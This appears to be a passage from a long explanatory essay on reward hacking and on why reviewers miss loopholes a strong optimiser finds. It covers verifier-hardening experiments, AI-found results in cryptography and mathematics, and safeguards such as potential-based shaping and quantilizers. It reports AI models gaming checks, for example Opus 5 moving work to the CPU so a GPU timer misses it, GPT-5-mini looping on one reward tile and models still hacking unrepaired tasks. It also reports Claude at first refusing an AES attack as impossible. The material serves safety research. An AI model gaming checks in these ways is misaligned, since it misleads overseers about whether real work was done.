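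The June version reported 28.6%, or 14 tasks. The later comparison showed that in three of them, every "wrong" repair that passed was the correct one. This happened much more often when Rajan did not show Sonnet 5.5 the correct repair. In that case, 28 of its 91 passing attacks were the correct repair, and the share of hackable tasks fell to 32.0%. If a bug is simple, fixing it may be the easiest way to pass the tests.

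An AI model chooses the inputs used to run the code, and it may not choose one that reveals a difference. A repair can also differ from the official one and still be acceptable. Counting only differences on cases that the bug report describes lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

A loophole in a task also doesn't always mislead anyone in practice. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan's attacker found loopholes in 9 of 112 tasks. Five leading models had submitted 1,344 passing solutions, of which AI reviewers confirmed only 12 as wrong. In one public set of training data, however, they judged 60 of 873 rewarded solutions, or 6.9%, to be wrong repairs. Training a model on that data would have taught it some of these mistakes.

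### Solutions beyond the attacker's ability

The loop can fix only the loopholes its attacker finds. An attacker that finds a loophole in one attempt out of ten will miss it three times in a row 73% of the time, and the loop may then stop. In a KernelBench task, the weaker attacker failed three times to exploit a verifier that timed work on the GPU. Opus 5 then moved most of the work to the CPU, where the timer did not count it.

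Loopholes that people invented were also harder to block in Zhong and colleagues' earlier experiment. On Terminal Bench, the loop reduced the success rate of a stronger model's attacks from 39% to 17%, but that of attacks based on human ideas only from 50% to 39%. Zhong and colleagues think some of the human ideas required creative leaps that their attackers could not yet make.

Rajan found further weaknesses without using an attacker, by spoiling correct outputs in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and checking whether the verifier still accepted them. In five of 40 scientific tasks, the verifier accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. Simple attacks had failed on all five, and a more persistent attacker failed on the four it finished. An attacker looks for a shortcut, so it can overlook a tolerance that is too generous.

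Models become able to exploit some loopholes only as they learn. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared repairing tasks before training with repairing them during training, using 256 programming tasks built around eight types of flaw. In some runs, they also copied each repair to similar tasks.

| Repairs | Tasks repaired | Average rate of hacking during training |
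|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.9% |
| Before training, one task at a time | 9 | 37.2% |
| Before training, copied to similar tasks | 192 | 0.05% |
| During training, one task at a time | 81 | 0.30% |
| During training, copied to similar tasks | 256 | 0.06% |

Searching each task once in advance achieved nothing in this experiment, because the attacker could break so few tasks. Either copying the repairs or continuing to make them during training was enough to nearly eliminate hacking. The early search found nothing in the 64 tasks with two of the eight types of flaw, and only repairs during training covered those. The model was small and had already learned from 3,000 examples of hacking, so the rates may not carry over to other runs.

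Waiting for the model to expose loopholes also has a drawback, because the model may keep hacking on other tasks after the repairs. When Lu and colleagues began repairing the training tasks of a model that already hacked frequently, it stopped hacking them within two steps. At the end of the run, it still hacked in 86% of attempts on other, unrepaired tasks.

### Mistaken judges and repairs that exclude honest work

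If the judge in Zeng and colleagues' loop mistakes a cheat for honest work, the fixer never receives it. Their final success rates also depend on an AI judge. Rajan tested an AI judge on a related job, deciding whether a new test blocks a known wrong repair. Running the tests could settle 61 of the judge's "yes" answers, and 30 of those were wrong. In one run the judge classified seven hackable tasks as repaired, but only one was. Zeng and colleagues' loop has some protection against this kind of error, because the attacker tries again after every repair.

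New tests can also reject correct work. Of 105 AI-written tests that Rajan could check, 65 failed on the correct repair. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues checked each change to the verifier against only one known solution, and the final verifier blocked every honest attempt as well as every attack. The known solution did not use the standard way of loading a program shown in the task's instructions, so it kept passing after the fixer had blocked that method. Once they relaxed two of the restrictions, 98% of one model's honest attempts passed, and the attacks still failed.

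Zeng and colleagues check repairs with both stored solutions and a fresh attempt, because stored solutions alone can miss a problem. In one task, all 11 stored solutions passed after a repair, but a new solution failed because it needed a file that the fixer had taken off the list. Opus 5's honest success on Terminal Bench was 71.2% without any of the checks, compared with 91.2% for the full loop. Even with the checks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success on the SETA tasks fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

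Unusual honest solutions are most at risk, because neither the stored examples nor one fresh attempt is likely to include them. A verifier that has been repaired many times might therefore reject a welcome surprise like Move 37. Zeng and colleagues tell the fixer to test what a program does rather than how it is written, which should leave more room for unfamiliar methods.

For some tasks, no change to the verifier will close the loophole. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover it. From inside the test environment, the result looks identical to ordinary deletion, so the designers would have to rebuild the environment to let the verifier detect the difference.

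## What a failure to imagine a bad solution shows

A team may try guide words, premortems and AI attackers until nobody can find another loophole. How confident the team can then be that none is left depends on how likely its search was to find a loophole if one existed.

### From "we found none" to "there is none"

Let $p$ be the probability, before anyone looks, that a bad solution exists, meaning one that scores well and that the designers would reject. Let $d$ be the chance that the search would find it if it does exist. The search can come up empty in two ways. Either a bad solution exists and the search misses it, with probability $p(1-d)$, or there is none, with probability $1-p$. After an empty search, the probability that one exists is therefore

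$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose the team starts with $p = 0.5$ and fails to imagine a bad solution. If $d$ is 0.9, the probability that one exists falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If $d$ is 0.3, it falls only to 0.35/0.85, or about 41%.

| Chance of finding a bad solution that exists ($d$) | Probability left, starting from 50% | Probability left, starting from 10% |
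|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41% | 7.2% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 4.3% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.1% |

All of these searches end with the same empty list, so the team can't infer $d$ from the result. People's impressions are a poor guide too, since Gettys's students badly underestimated how many good ideas they had missed. It is better to plant some flaws and count how many the reviewers find. If they find nine out of ten, $d$ is about 0.9 for flaws of that kind. But somebody had to invent the planted flaws, so this estimate may be much too high for flaws that nobody on the team would invent.

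Extra reviewers help less if they think alike. If ten reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will find it. If none does, a 50% probability that the flaw exists falls to about 3%. But if there is an even chance that the flaw lies somewhere none of them would look, perhaps because they all trained in the same field, then $d$, the chance that at least one finds it, is only about 0.49, and the probability falls only to 34%.

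The risk also depends on how differently the optimiser searches from the reviewers. Let $s$ be the chance that it finds a bad solution they missed. The risk is the probability left after the review, multiplied by $s$. If the optimiser searches much as the reviewers did, it will probably miss what they missed. With 41% left and $s = 0.05$, the risk is about 2%. If it tries things that no reviewer would, $s$ might be 0.9, and the risk is then 37%. The reviewers can't estimate $s$ from their own experience, because it depends on options they haven't thought of. In the hardening experiments, for example, a stronger model broke tasks that a weaker one had failed to break three times in a row.

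In 2026, AI models found solutions in several places where experts had searched for years, which gives some idea of how large $d$ had been.

### HAWK and two years of expert review

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is authentic. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. The US standards institute NIST called for new schemes of this kind in 2022, and HAWK survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

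The attack halves HAWK's key strength. A strength of $n$ bits means an attacker needs about $2^n$ steps, so a scheme that should take $2^{128}$ steps to break would take only $2^{64}$. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its larger keys are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the strength, but efficiency was the scheme's main attraction, and its designers withdrew it.

Human researchers could have found the weakness. According to the cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack used well-known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the designer Léo Ducas says three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on a possible attack, thinks only one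 modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

HAWK therefore shows that experts can spend two years close to a weakness without finding it. Their near misses were evidence of a flaw even at the time. The formula only records whether a search found something, but reviewers who keep almost succeeding should raise their estimate that a flaw exists. The starting probability was not low either. Anthropic points out that researchers had broken several candidates in NIST's earlier competition, including SIKE, which they broke completely in an hour on a laptop.

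### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and computes a new list of the same length by adding and multiplying. It is locally reversible if, near any given point, different inputs always give different outputs. The Jacobian conjecture was that every locally reversible polynomial map is reversible everywhere, so that no two inputs share an output, however far apart they are.

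In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map in three dimensions that breaks this rule. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Its three outputs are

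$$\begin{aligned}&(1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ &y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ &2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\end{aligned}$$

Anyone with a pocket calculator can check that the inputs $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ all give $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. It takes only a little more work to show that the map is reversible near every point, by calculating that its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere.

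A solution this easy to check can still be extremely hard to find. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains that for a map of this size, about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to vanish at once, far more than the number of coefficients one can adjust. Trying maps one after another was therefore highly unlikely to work. For such a search, $d$ would have been close to zero even after decades.

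Mathematicians found a geometric explanation for the map soon after it became known. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear expression, so three different inputs produce the same output. Turning this idea into a map on ordinary three-dimensional space takes what Tao calls a miracle, for which he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

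Mathematicians had also failed to prove the conjecture, and this should have counted too. Let $c$ be the chance that they would have found a proof if the conjecture were true. After both searches fail, the probability that a counterexample exists is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-c)}$$

If $c$ and $d$ are equal, this is $p$, so the two failures cancel out. The same reasoning applies to a team that can't find a loophole but has also failed to prove that there is none. If a proof would have been easy to find for a sound system, failing to find one is evidence of a loophole.

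### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list is satisfied. Each condition involves three variables, such as "$A$ is true, $B$ is false or $C$ is true". Trying every setting takes about $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c$ above zero.

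In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that needs only

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, apart from some less important factors. The exponent still grows with $n$, but as a share of $n$ it shrinks towards zero, so it eventually drops below $cn$ for any $c$. It shrinks very slowly. If we ignore the constant that the $O$ stands for and use natural logarithms, the exponent is about $0.71n$ for a million variables and $0.36n$ for $10^{100}$ variables.

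Lance Fortnow, who studies the difficulty of computing problems, explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on the hypothesis and have lost that support, but may still be true. The algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. It also does not settle whether P equals NP, which asks whether 3-SAT and thousands of equivalent problems have efficient algorithms. Fortnow expects that the algorithm will never beat the methods people already use to solve such problems in practice.

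His co-blogger William Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing the hypothesis about two years earlier, and published them afterwards in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His main reason was that lots of people had looked for a faster algorithm without success. He had believed two similar conjectures for the same reason, and Anthropic refuted both of them in the same period:

| Problem | Steps that experts thought necessary | Steps the new algorithm needs |
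|---|---|---|
| Do any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero? | About $n^2$ | $n^{1.9992}$ |
| What is the shortest route between every pair of $n$ places? | About $n^3$ | $n^{2.9995}$ |

For a list of a million numbers, $n^{1.9992}$ is only about 1% less than $n^2$. The experts were wrong about the exact limit but nearly right about how fast anyone could solve the problem. A claim that nothing beats a threshold is much more likely to be wrong than a claim that nothing beats it by a wide margin. HAWK had a similar problem because its designers had deliberately pushed it towards maximum efficiency. "We went one step too far," Ducas told Leiden University.

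Gasarch had a better argument for believing that P does not equal NP. An efficient algorithm for 3-SAT would lead to efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. People who looked for fast ways to solve any of the thousands of equivalent problems were therefore in effect all looking for the same thing, which makes $d$ larger. Gasarch regretted knowing of no comparable result for the three conjectures that later fell. Fortnow still believes that P and NP differ, but writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that his reasons are "not a proof".

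### Why a long search can be a weak one

A problem can stay open for many years without people looking very hard for a particular answer. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that people's belief in the conjecture probably limited their progress. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told the magazine that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

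Someone who doubts the accepted view may search in different places. In the talk *On the Strong Exponential*, the computer scientist Ryan Williams said he believed that a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false, although most of his colleagues disagreed. He said this belief had led him to many ideas he would never have found otherwise. The stronger version was disproved at the same time as the ordinary one.

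AI models can also give up too early and miss solutions that exist. Anthropic asked Claude to improve on the best known attack against a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic. At first Claude refused to try because it considered an improvement impossible. A researcher told it that models tend not to try for this reason, and later runs found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use. In the work on HAWK, one of two copies of the model dismissed the key idea as infeasible, and the attack succeeded because the other copy kept working on it.

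All of these cases come from the successes, however, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts miss something. Suppose that half of all new signature schemes have a serious flaw. If reviewers find 90% of such flaws, a new scheme has a 5% chance of passing review with a flaw. If they find only 30%, the chance is 35%. Finding a missed flaw in one scheme picked at random would therefore favour the lower figure by seven to one. But if somebody tests 20 schemes with a perfect attacker and announces only the failures, there would be at least one to announce 64% of the time with the better reviewers and almost always with the worse ones, so one announcement barely helps to tell them apart.

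OpenAI's model attempted roughly 4,000 mathematical problems, and the company reported full or partial results for 372 families of them. Some of those results confirmed what experts believed. By Gasarch's count, only one of his four favourite assumptions, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. The refutations show that $d$ can be well below 1 even when capable people have looked for years, but not that expert searches are worthless.

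### Predicting the win but not the moves

There is also a general argument that people should expect to miss some of a stronger searcher's options. The encyclopaedia entry *Vingean uncertainty* is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human with greatly increased intelligence. An editor replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

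As *Vingean uncertainty* explains, if you could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers played much worse than the machine, so they could not have predicted all its moves, but they could still predict that it would beat them.

You can be sure of the result of a chess game without knowing the moves that produce it. Suppose you give Deep Blue a 50% chance of playing one move, 30% for another and 20% for a third. A second program, RandomBlue, chooses its move at random with exactly those chances. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you would expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue plays the least likely move, that move probably has a strength you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one chosen by chance.

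Move 37 is the best-known example. AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose it, as the Go professional Fan Hui recalls on Google Arts & Culture. A forecaster who listed the 20 most likely moves would almost certainly have left it out. Marc Lanctot, who helped build the program, watched the game with colleagues in London. He told Dharna and colleagues that the London group's commentator, a strong player, was surprised, and that the group spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would go. Even with the move in front of them, they could not tell whether it was good. The move helped AlphaGo win that game, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

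AlphaGo's only loss to Lee Sedol came in the fourth game. According to Google DeepMind, Lee's Move 78 in that game was as improbable as AlphaGo's Move 37, and it helped him win. A weaker player can therefore surprise a stronger one, so we can predict the winner only with some probability. Predicting the winner also requires knowing who is stronger. Expert poker players were shocked when the program Libratus beat them in 2017, because an earlier program had lost to people in 2015.

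Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the argument into a short proof. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any human, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system. This contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter than any human, so nobody can make such predictions.

The proof works best for board games, where choosing a move is the whole task. In other tasks, predicting the system's decisions may not be enough to match its performance, just as you can predict that a surgeon will operate even if you couldn't perform the operation yourself. The prediction must also come from the person's own ability, because someone who runs a copy of the system can predict what it will do without being as smart as it is.

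The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. If nobody can predict every decision, then each person gets at least one wrong, but not necessarily more. Many moves in a chess game are obvious recaptures that a beginner would expect, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than random guessing. The proof also doesn't show that any of the unpredicted decisions are harmful. It gives good reason to doubt that a list of a stronger system's options is complete, but no estimate of how much is missing.

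### Options that people can't hold in mind

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives a broader account that does not depend on the system being smarter. A system is cognitively uncontainable in some domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds and can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program's play on the board is uncontainable for a novice, but the novice knows that the program won't knock the board over, so the program is easy to contain in the wider world.

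A system can surprise us with a solution only in a rich domain, one that we can neither search fully nor bound with confidence. A huge number of options is not enough, since we can predict the pressure of a box of gas despite its enormous number of possible arrangements. The system must also be able to reach the options we have missed, and must search among them. It need not be more capable than we are in general, because a simple program can try options that people don't consider. Yudkowsky thinks this explains most anecdotes about surprising algorithms, and it fits the evolved circuit that turned out to be a radio.

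In the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, people would not recognise the winning option even if they saw it. Yudkowsky's example is somebody in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces. But if you showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it.

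In the formula, $d$ is the chance that the reviewers think of an option multiplied by the chance that they recognise it as a problem. In ordinary cases the first factor is low, so more ideas or more reviewers will help. With the air conditioner the second factor is close to zero, so a longer brainstorming session would barely raise $d$.

The strong form applies only if the system has access to useful facts that people don't know, and can act on them. How likely this is depends on the domain. Human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, and people have often been surprised by new ways to manipulate one another. Chemistry is much better understood, so we can be confident that even a very intelligent system could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The 21st century's advantage over the 11th also came from hundreds of years of experiments. A system that can't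 run experiments would have to infer new facts from what people already know.

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) argues that some important facts are probably beyond human understanding. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution should have given humans little more intelligence than they needed to survive. He adds a statistical argument, which he calls crude. Every other species lacks some of the abilities it would need to understand physical reality fully, so we probably do too. But the same reasoning would predict that humans can't do science, since no other species does. The energy argument is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show whether a particular AI system could use anything we can't understand.

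None of the recent discoveries is a clear example of the strong form. People could follow the attack on HAWK, explained most of the Jacobian counterexample, and posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. Move 37 is now part of ordinary Go knowledge. However, a solution that nobody could understand would be less likely to appear among accepted results. Claude found its improved attack on the weakened AES in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

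### Where people can still set limits

Some domains are small enough to search completely. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, so a computer can check them all. Then $d$ is 1, and the formula gives a probability of zero that the search missed a winning strategy. A perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the game. Yudkowsky warns that this result covers only moves on the board, while the computer that makes them is part of a much richer world. If the computer could send messages, for example, it might offer somebody money to distract the opponent.

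People can also prove limits that hold for any searcher. In October 2026 OpenAI found a way to multiply two $n \times n$ tables of numbers in about $n^{2.25}$ steps. For the next few weeks, the only reason to think this was the best possible exponent was that nobody had beaten it. In November OpenAI proved that every method that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 500 million. No future AI system will find such a method that needs fewer, and we know this without estimating $d$. The proof doesn't cover methods that work on the individual bits of the numbers. Gasarch admits it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove such a limit.

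Physical laws set limits in the same way, as the physicist Michael Nielsen argued in a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes. Thermodynamics would limit even an air conditioner invented in the 31st century. If it kept a room at 20 degrees and released the heat outdoors at 35 degrees, it could remove at most about 20 units of heat for each unit of electricity, whatever its design. But this limit assumes that the heat goes into the warm air. If there is a river at 15 degrees nearby, heat will flow into it with almost no electricity. A limit is only as reliable as its assumptions about what the system can use, and Krenn's limit of nine dimensions failed because one such assumption was wrong.

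Another reply is that even superhuman programs mostly play in ways that people recognise. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts can make sense of most of its moves. A related program, AlphaGo Zero, trained at Go for 40 days without human examples. David Silver says it discovered all the standard corner sequences that people play, then began to discard some of them in favour of its own. Predictions based on human Go books would have been more accurate in the middle of its training than at the end.

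Go players had still missed a good deal despite long experience. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied about seven decades of professional games. Scientific American reports that the quality of the players' decisions was roughly constant for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. The players also introduced new moves earlier in their games. This suggests that better moves had always been available and that people could learn them from programs, although the study can't prove that the programs caused the improvement.

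Recognisable behaviour is less reassuring when one bad option is enough to do harm than when the danger lies in a system's general style. If an expert's list of likely moves includes a program's actual move 99% of the time, and the misses are independent, the chance that it includes all 100 moves the program makes in a game is only 37%.

### What stays predictable

The most useful prediction about a strong search is that it will score well on its actual objective. Deep Blue's programmers could rely on this because winning was both the objective and what they wanted. When the objective is a proxy, the same prediction can be a reason for concern. If the office robot is capable enough, its designers can be confident that the camera will detect no litter at the end of the hour, but they can't tell from this whether the litter will be in the bin.

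People can sometimes predict the means as well. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a huge alien machine whose purpose we don't know. If it contained superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried power efficiently, since power is useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom suggested that we could use economics to predict some behaviour of competing superintelligent systems. These predictions are quite general, and to make them we have to assume that the systems are competent and have goals that require resources.

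Large-scale results can be easier to predict than details. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of them, the only way to learn the exact pattern is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld could still predict the overall behaviour of some of these systems with a simpler model that left out small details. A forecaster may therefore be able to predict how much electricity a system will use without knowing what it will use the electricity for. This works only if the omitted details don't affect the result the forecaster wants to predict.

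The surprises in games also tend to involve risk. In poker, Libratus sometimes bet thousands of dollars when only one or two hundred were at stake. Top players knew about such bets but had ignored them as typical of bad players. In the board game Diplomacy, the program Diplodocus once abandoned its entire homeland and still finished in an extremely strong position. Dharna and colleagues suggest that training on average reward leads programs to accept risks that human experts avoid, because people give more weight to the worst case. Even when designers can't predict which risks a system will take, they can expect it to leave less margin for error than an expert would, unless the objective rewards leaving one.

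## Safeguards that do not require foreseeing the solution

A team can limit the effects of loopholes it hasn't foreseen by using safeguards that cover a whole class of options. Each of these safeguards relies on an assumption, which may be easier to check than every possible loophole.

### A boat that scored more by not finishing

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, timing its turns to hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

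A boat in a racing game can score more by looping than by finishing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 100 seconds to finish, hits 40 targets worth 10 points each and gets 100 points at the line. It scores 500, and the game ends. If it circles the lagoon instead, earning 30 points every six seconds, it has 600 points after two minutes. Raising the prize for finishing to 1,000 points only delays the problem, because finishing is then worth 1,400 points and the circling boat passes that after 280 seconds.

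### Extra reward that cancels out around a loop

Designers often add reward for partial progress, because an agent rewarded only at the finish may never get there by chance. This practice, called reward shaping, can itself create loops that the agent repeats for reward. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching its goal. A designer then adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal.

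Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998. They rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of extra reward can never cause this. The designer gives every state $s$ of the game a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

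$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the bicycle, let $\gamma$ be 1 and let $\Phi$ be $-3$ times the number of steps left to the goal. A step forward then adds 3 points and a step back removes 3. Going forward and back loses 2 points overall, the same as without the extra reward.

To see why this works for any loop, suppose the agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. A reward at step $t$ counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, so the extra rewards add up to

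$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the game goes on indefinitely, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. If $\gamma$ is 1, the theorem requires that every game eventually ends, and the designer gives the end state a potential of zero. In both cases the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever route the agent takes. Every policy's score changes by the same amount, so the best and near-best policies remain the same.

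Suppose a boat race gives extra reward as a boat gets closer to the finish and takes away the same amount as it moves back. A boat that circles then gains no extra reward overall, so the designer doesn't have to know that the course has a lagoon where it could circle. DeepMind (2020) cites CoastRunners as a case where extra reward that was not designed this way changed which policy was best.

### What the theorem leaves open

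The theorem assumes that the original reward was right. If the points for targets are the objective, adding a potential for progress changes the scores for finishing and for circling by the same amount, so circling still wins by 100 points. The designer no longer has to foresee loops in the extra reward, but still has to get the original objective right.

The result also concerns the best policy, which a real search may never find. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on a text version of a boat race. The model moves around a small grid and earns visible reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score measures real progress around the track. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini often stepped on and off a single arrow tile. A reasoning version of the Chinese model Qwen3 completed laps without being told to.

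Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models by reinforcement learning on the visible reward. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero, compared with a hidden score of nearly 50 for completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao think the models settled on the loop so early that they never tried a full lap. The small difference in visible reward may also have contributed, since the reasoning model had earned only about 24 for its laps.

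Potential-based reward would have taken the points back whenever a model stepped off the tile. But the theorem rules out all profitable loops, including those the designer wants. A full lap of a circular track would therefore earn nothing extra unless the designer included the number of completed laps in the state.

### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

A different approach limits how far a search can move away from ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the "quantilizer", designed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$. With $q = 0.01$, a simple version could draw 1,000 actions from the distribution,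 score them and choose randomly among the best ten.

Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. An action outside the best fraction has $Q(a) = 0$. The actions inside it have a total probability of $q$ under $D$, so the quantilizer divides by $q$ to make their probabilities add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before:

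$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. The proof works for any measure of harm, so nobody has to know $c$ or which actions are harmful.

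Suppose people do something disastrous once in a million actions, and $q$ is 0.01. Out of 100 million ordinary actions, 100 are disastrous, and the quantilizer chooses at random from the best-scoring million. In the worst case, all 100 are in that million, so the chance of disaster is 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000. A system that always took the highest-scoring action would cause a disaster every time if a disastrous action scored highest.

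A smaller $q$ gives better scores but a weaker guarantee. If ordinary actions have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the trade-off looks like this:

| Fraction $q$ | Average score | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 99.995 | 1 in 100 |

Lowering $q$ far below 0.1 would be foolish in this example, because the score hardly improves while the risk keeps growing. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. The quantilizer already gives the best actions all the probability that the guarantee allows.

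The quantilizer's limit on an action's probability holds however high the action scores. Subtracting points for unusual actions and then taking the highest-scoring action gives no such guarantee, because a loophole that scores highly enough can outweigh the penalty, and the system will then choose it every time.

### Where the guarantee weakens

The bound is useful only if the trusted distribution is already very safe. In the earlier example of best-of-$n$ sampling, one answer in a hundred got the top score through a loophole. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would choose only from those answers and return a worthless one every time, whereas taking the best of 100 answers would return a worthless one only 63% of the time.

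It is also hard to confirm that a distribution is safe enough. To be 95% confident that disasters occur less than once in a million actions, a developer would have to examine about three million actions and find no disasters among them. The developer must be able to recognise a disaster but doesn't have to predict it.

Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of good that the score leaves out, and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. On average, the good and harm in people's actions cancel out. But a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ might choose only from the harmful half, because the bound limits how much the harm can grow but doesn't preserve the good that balanced it.

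Repeated decisions are a further problem. If a system makes three decisions in a row with $q = 0.01$ each time, a particular sequence can become $100 \times 100 \times 100$ times as likely, so one that a person would follow once in a million times could become certain. This matters when the harm comes from a combination of steps, such as opening a private file, connecting to an outside computer and sending the file there. If each decision does separate harm, the expected total harm is still at most 100 times the original.

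A designer could restore the original bound by having the system choose whole plans instead of single steps, but good plans are harder to find by sampling. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming that their harms are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm. Even then, small risks accumulate, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per decision becomes a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 decisions.

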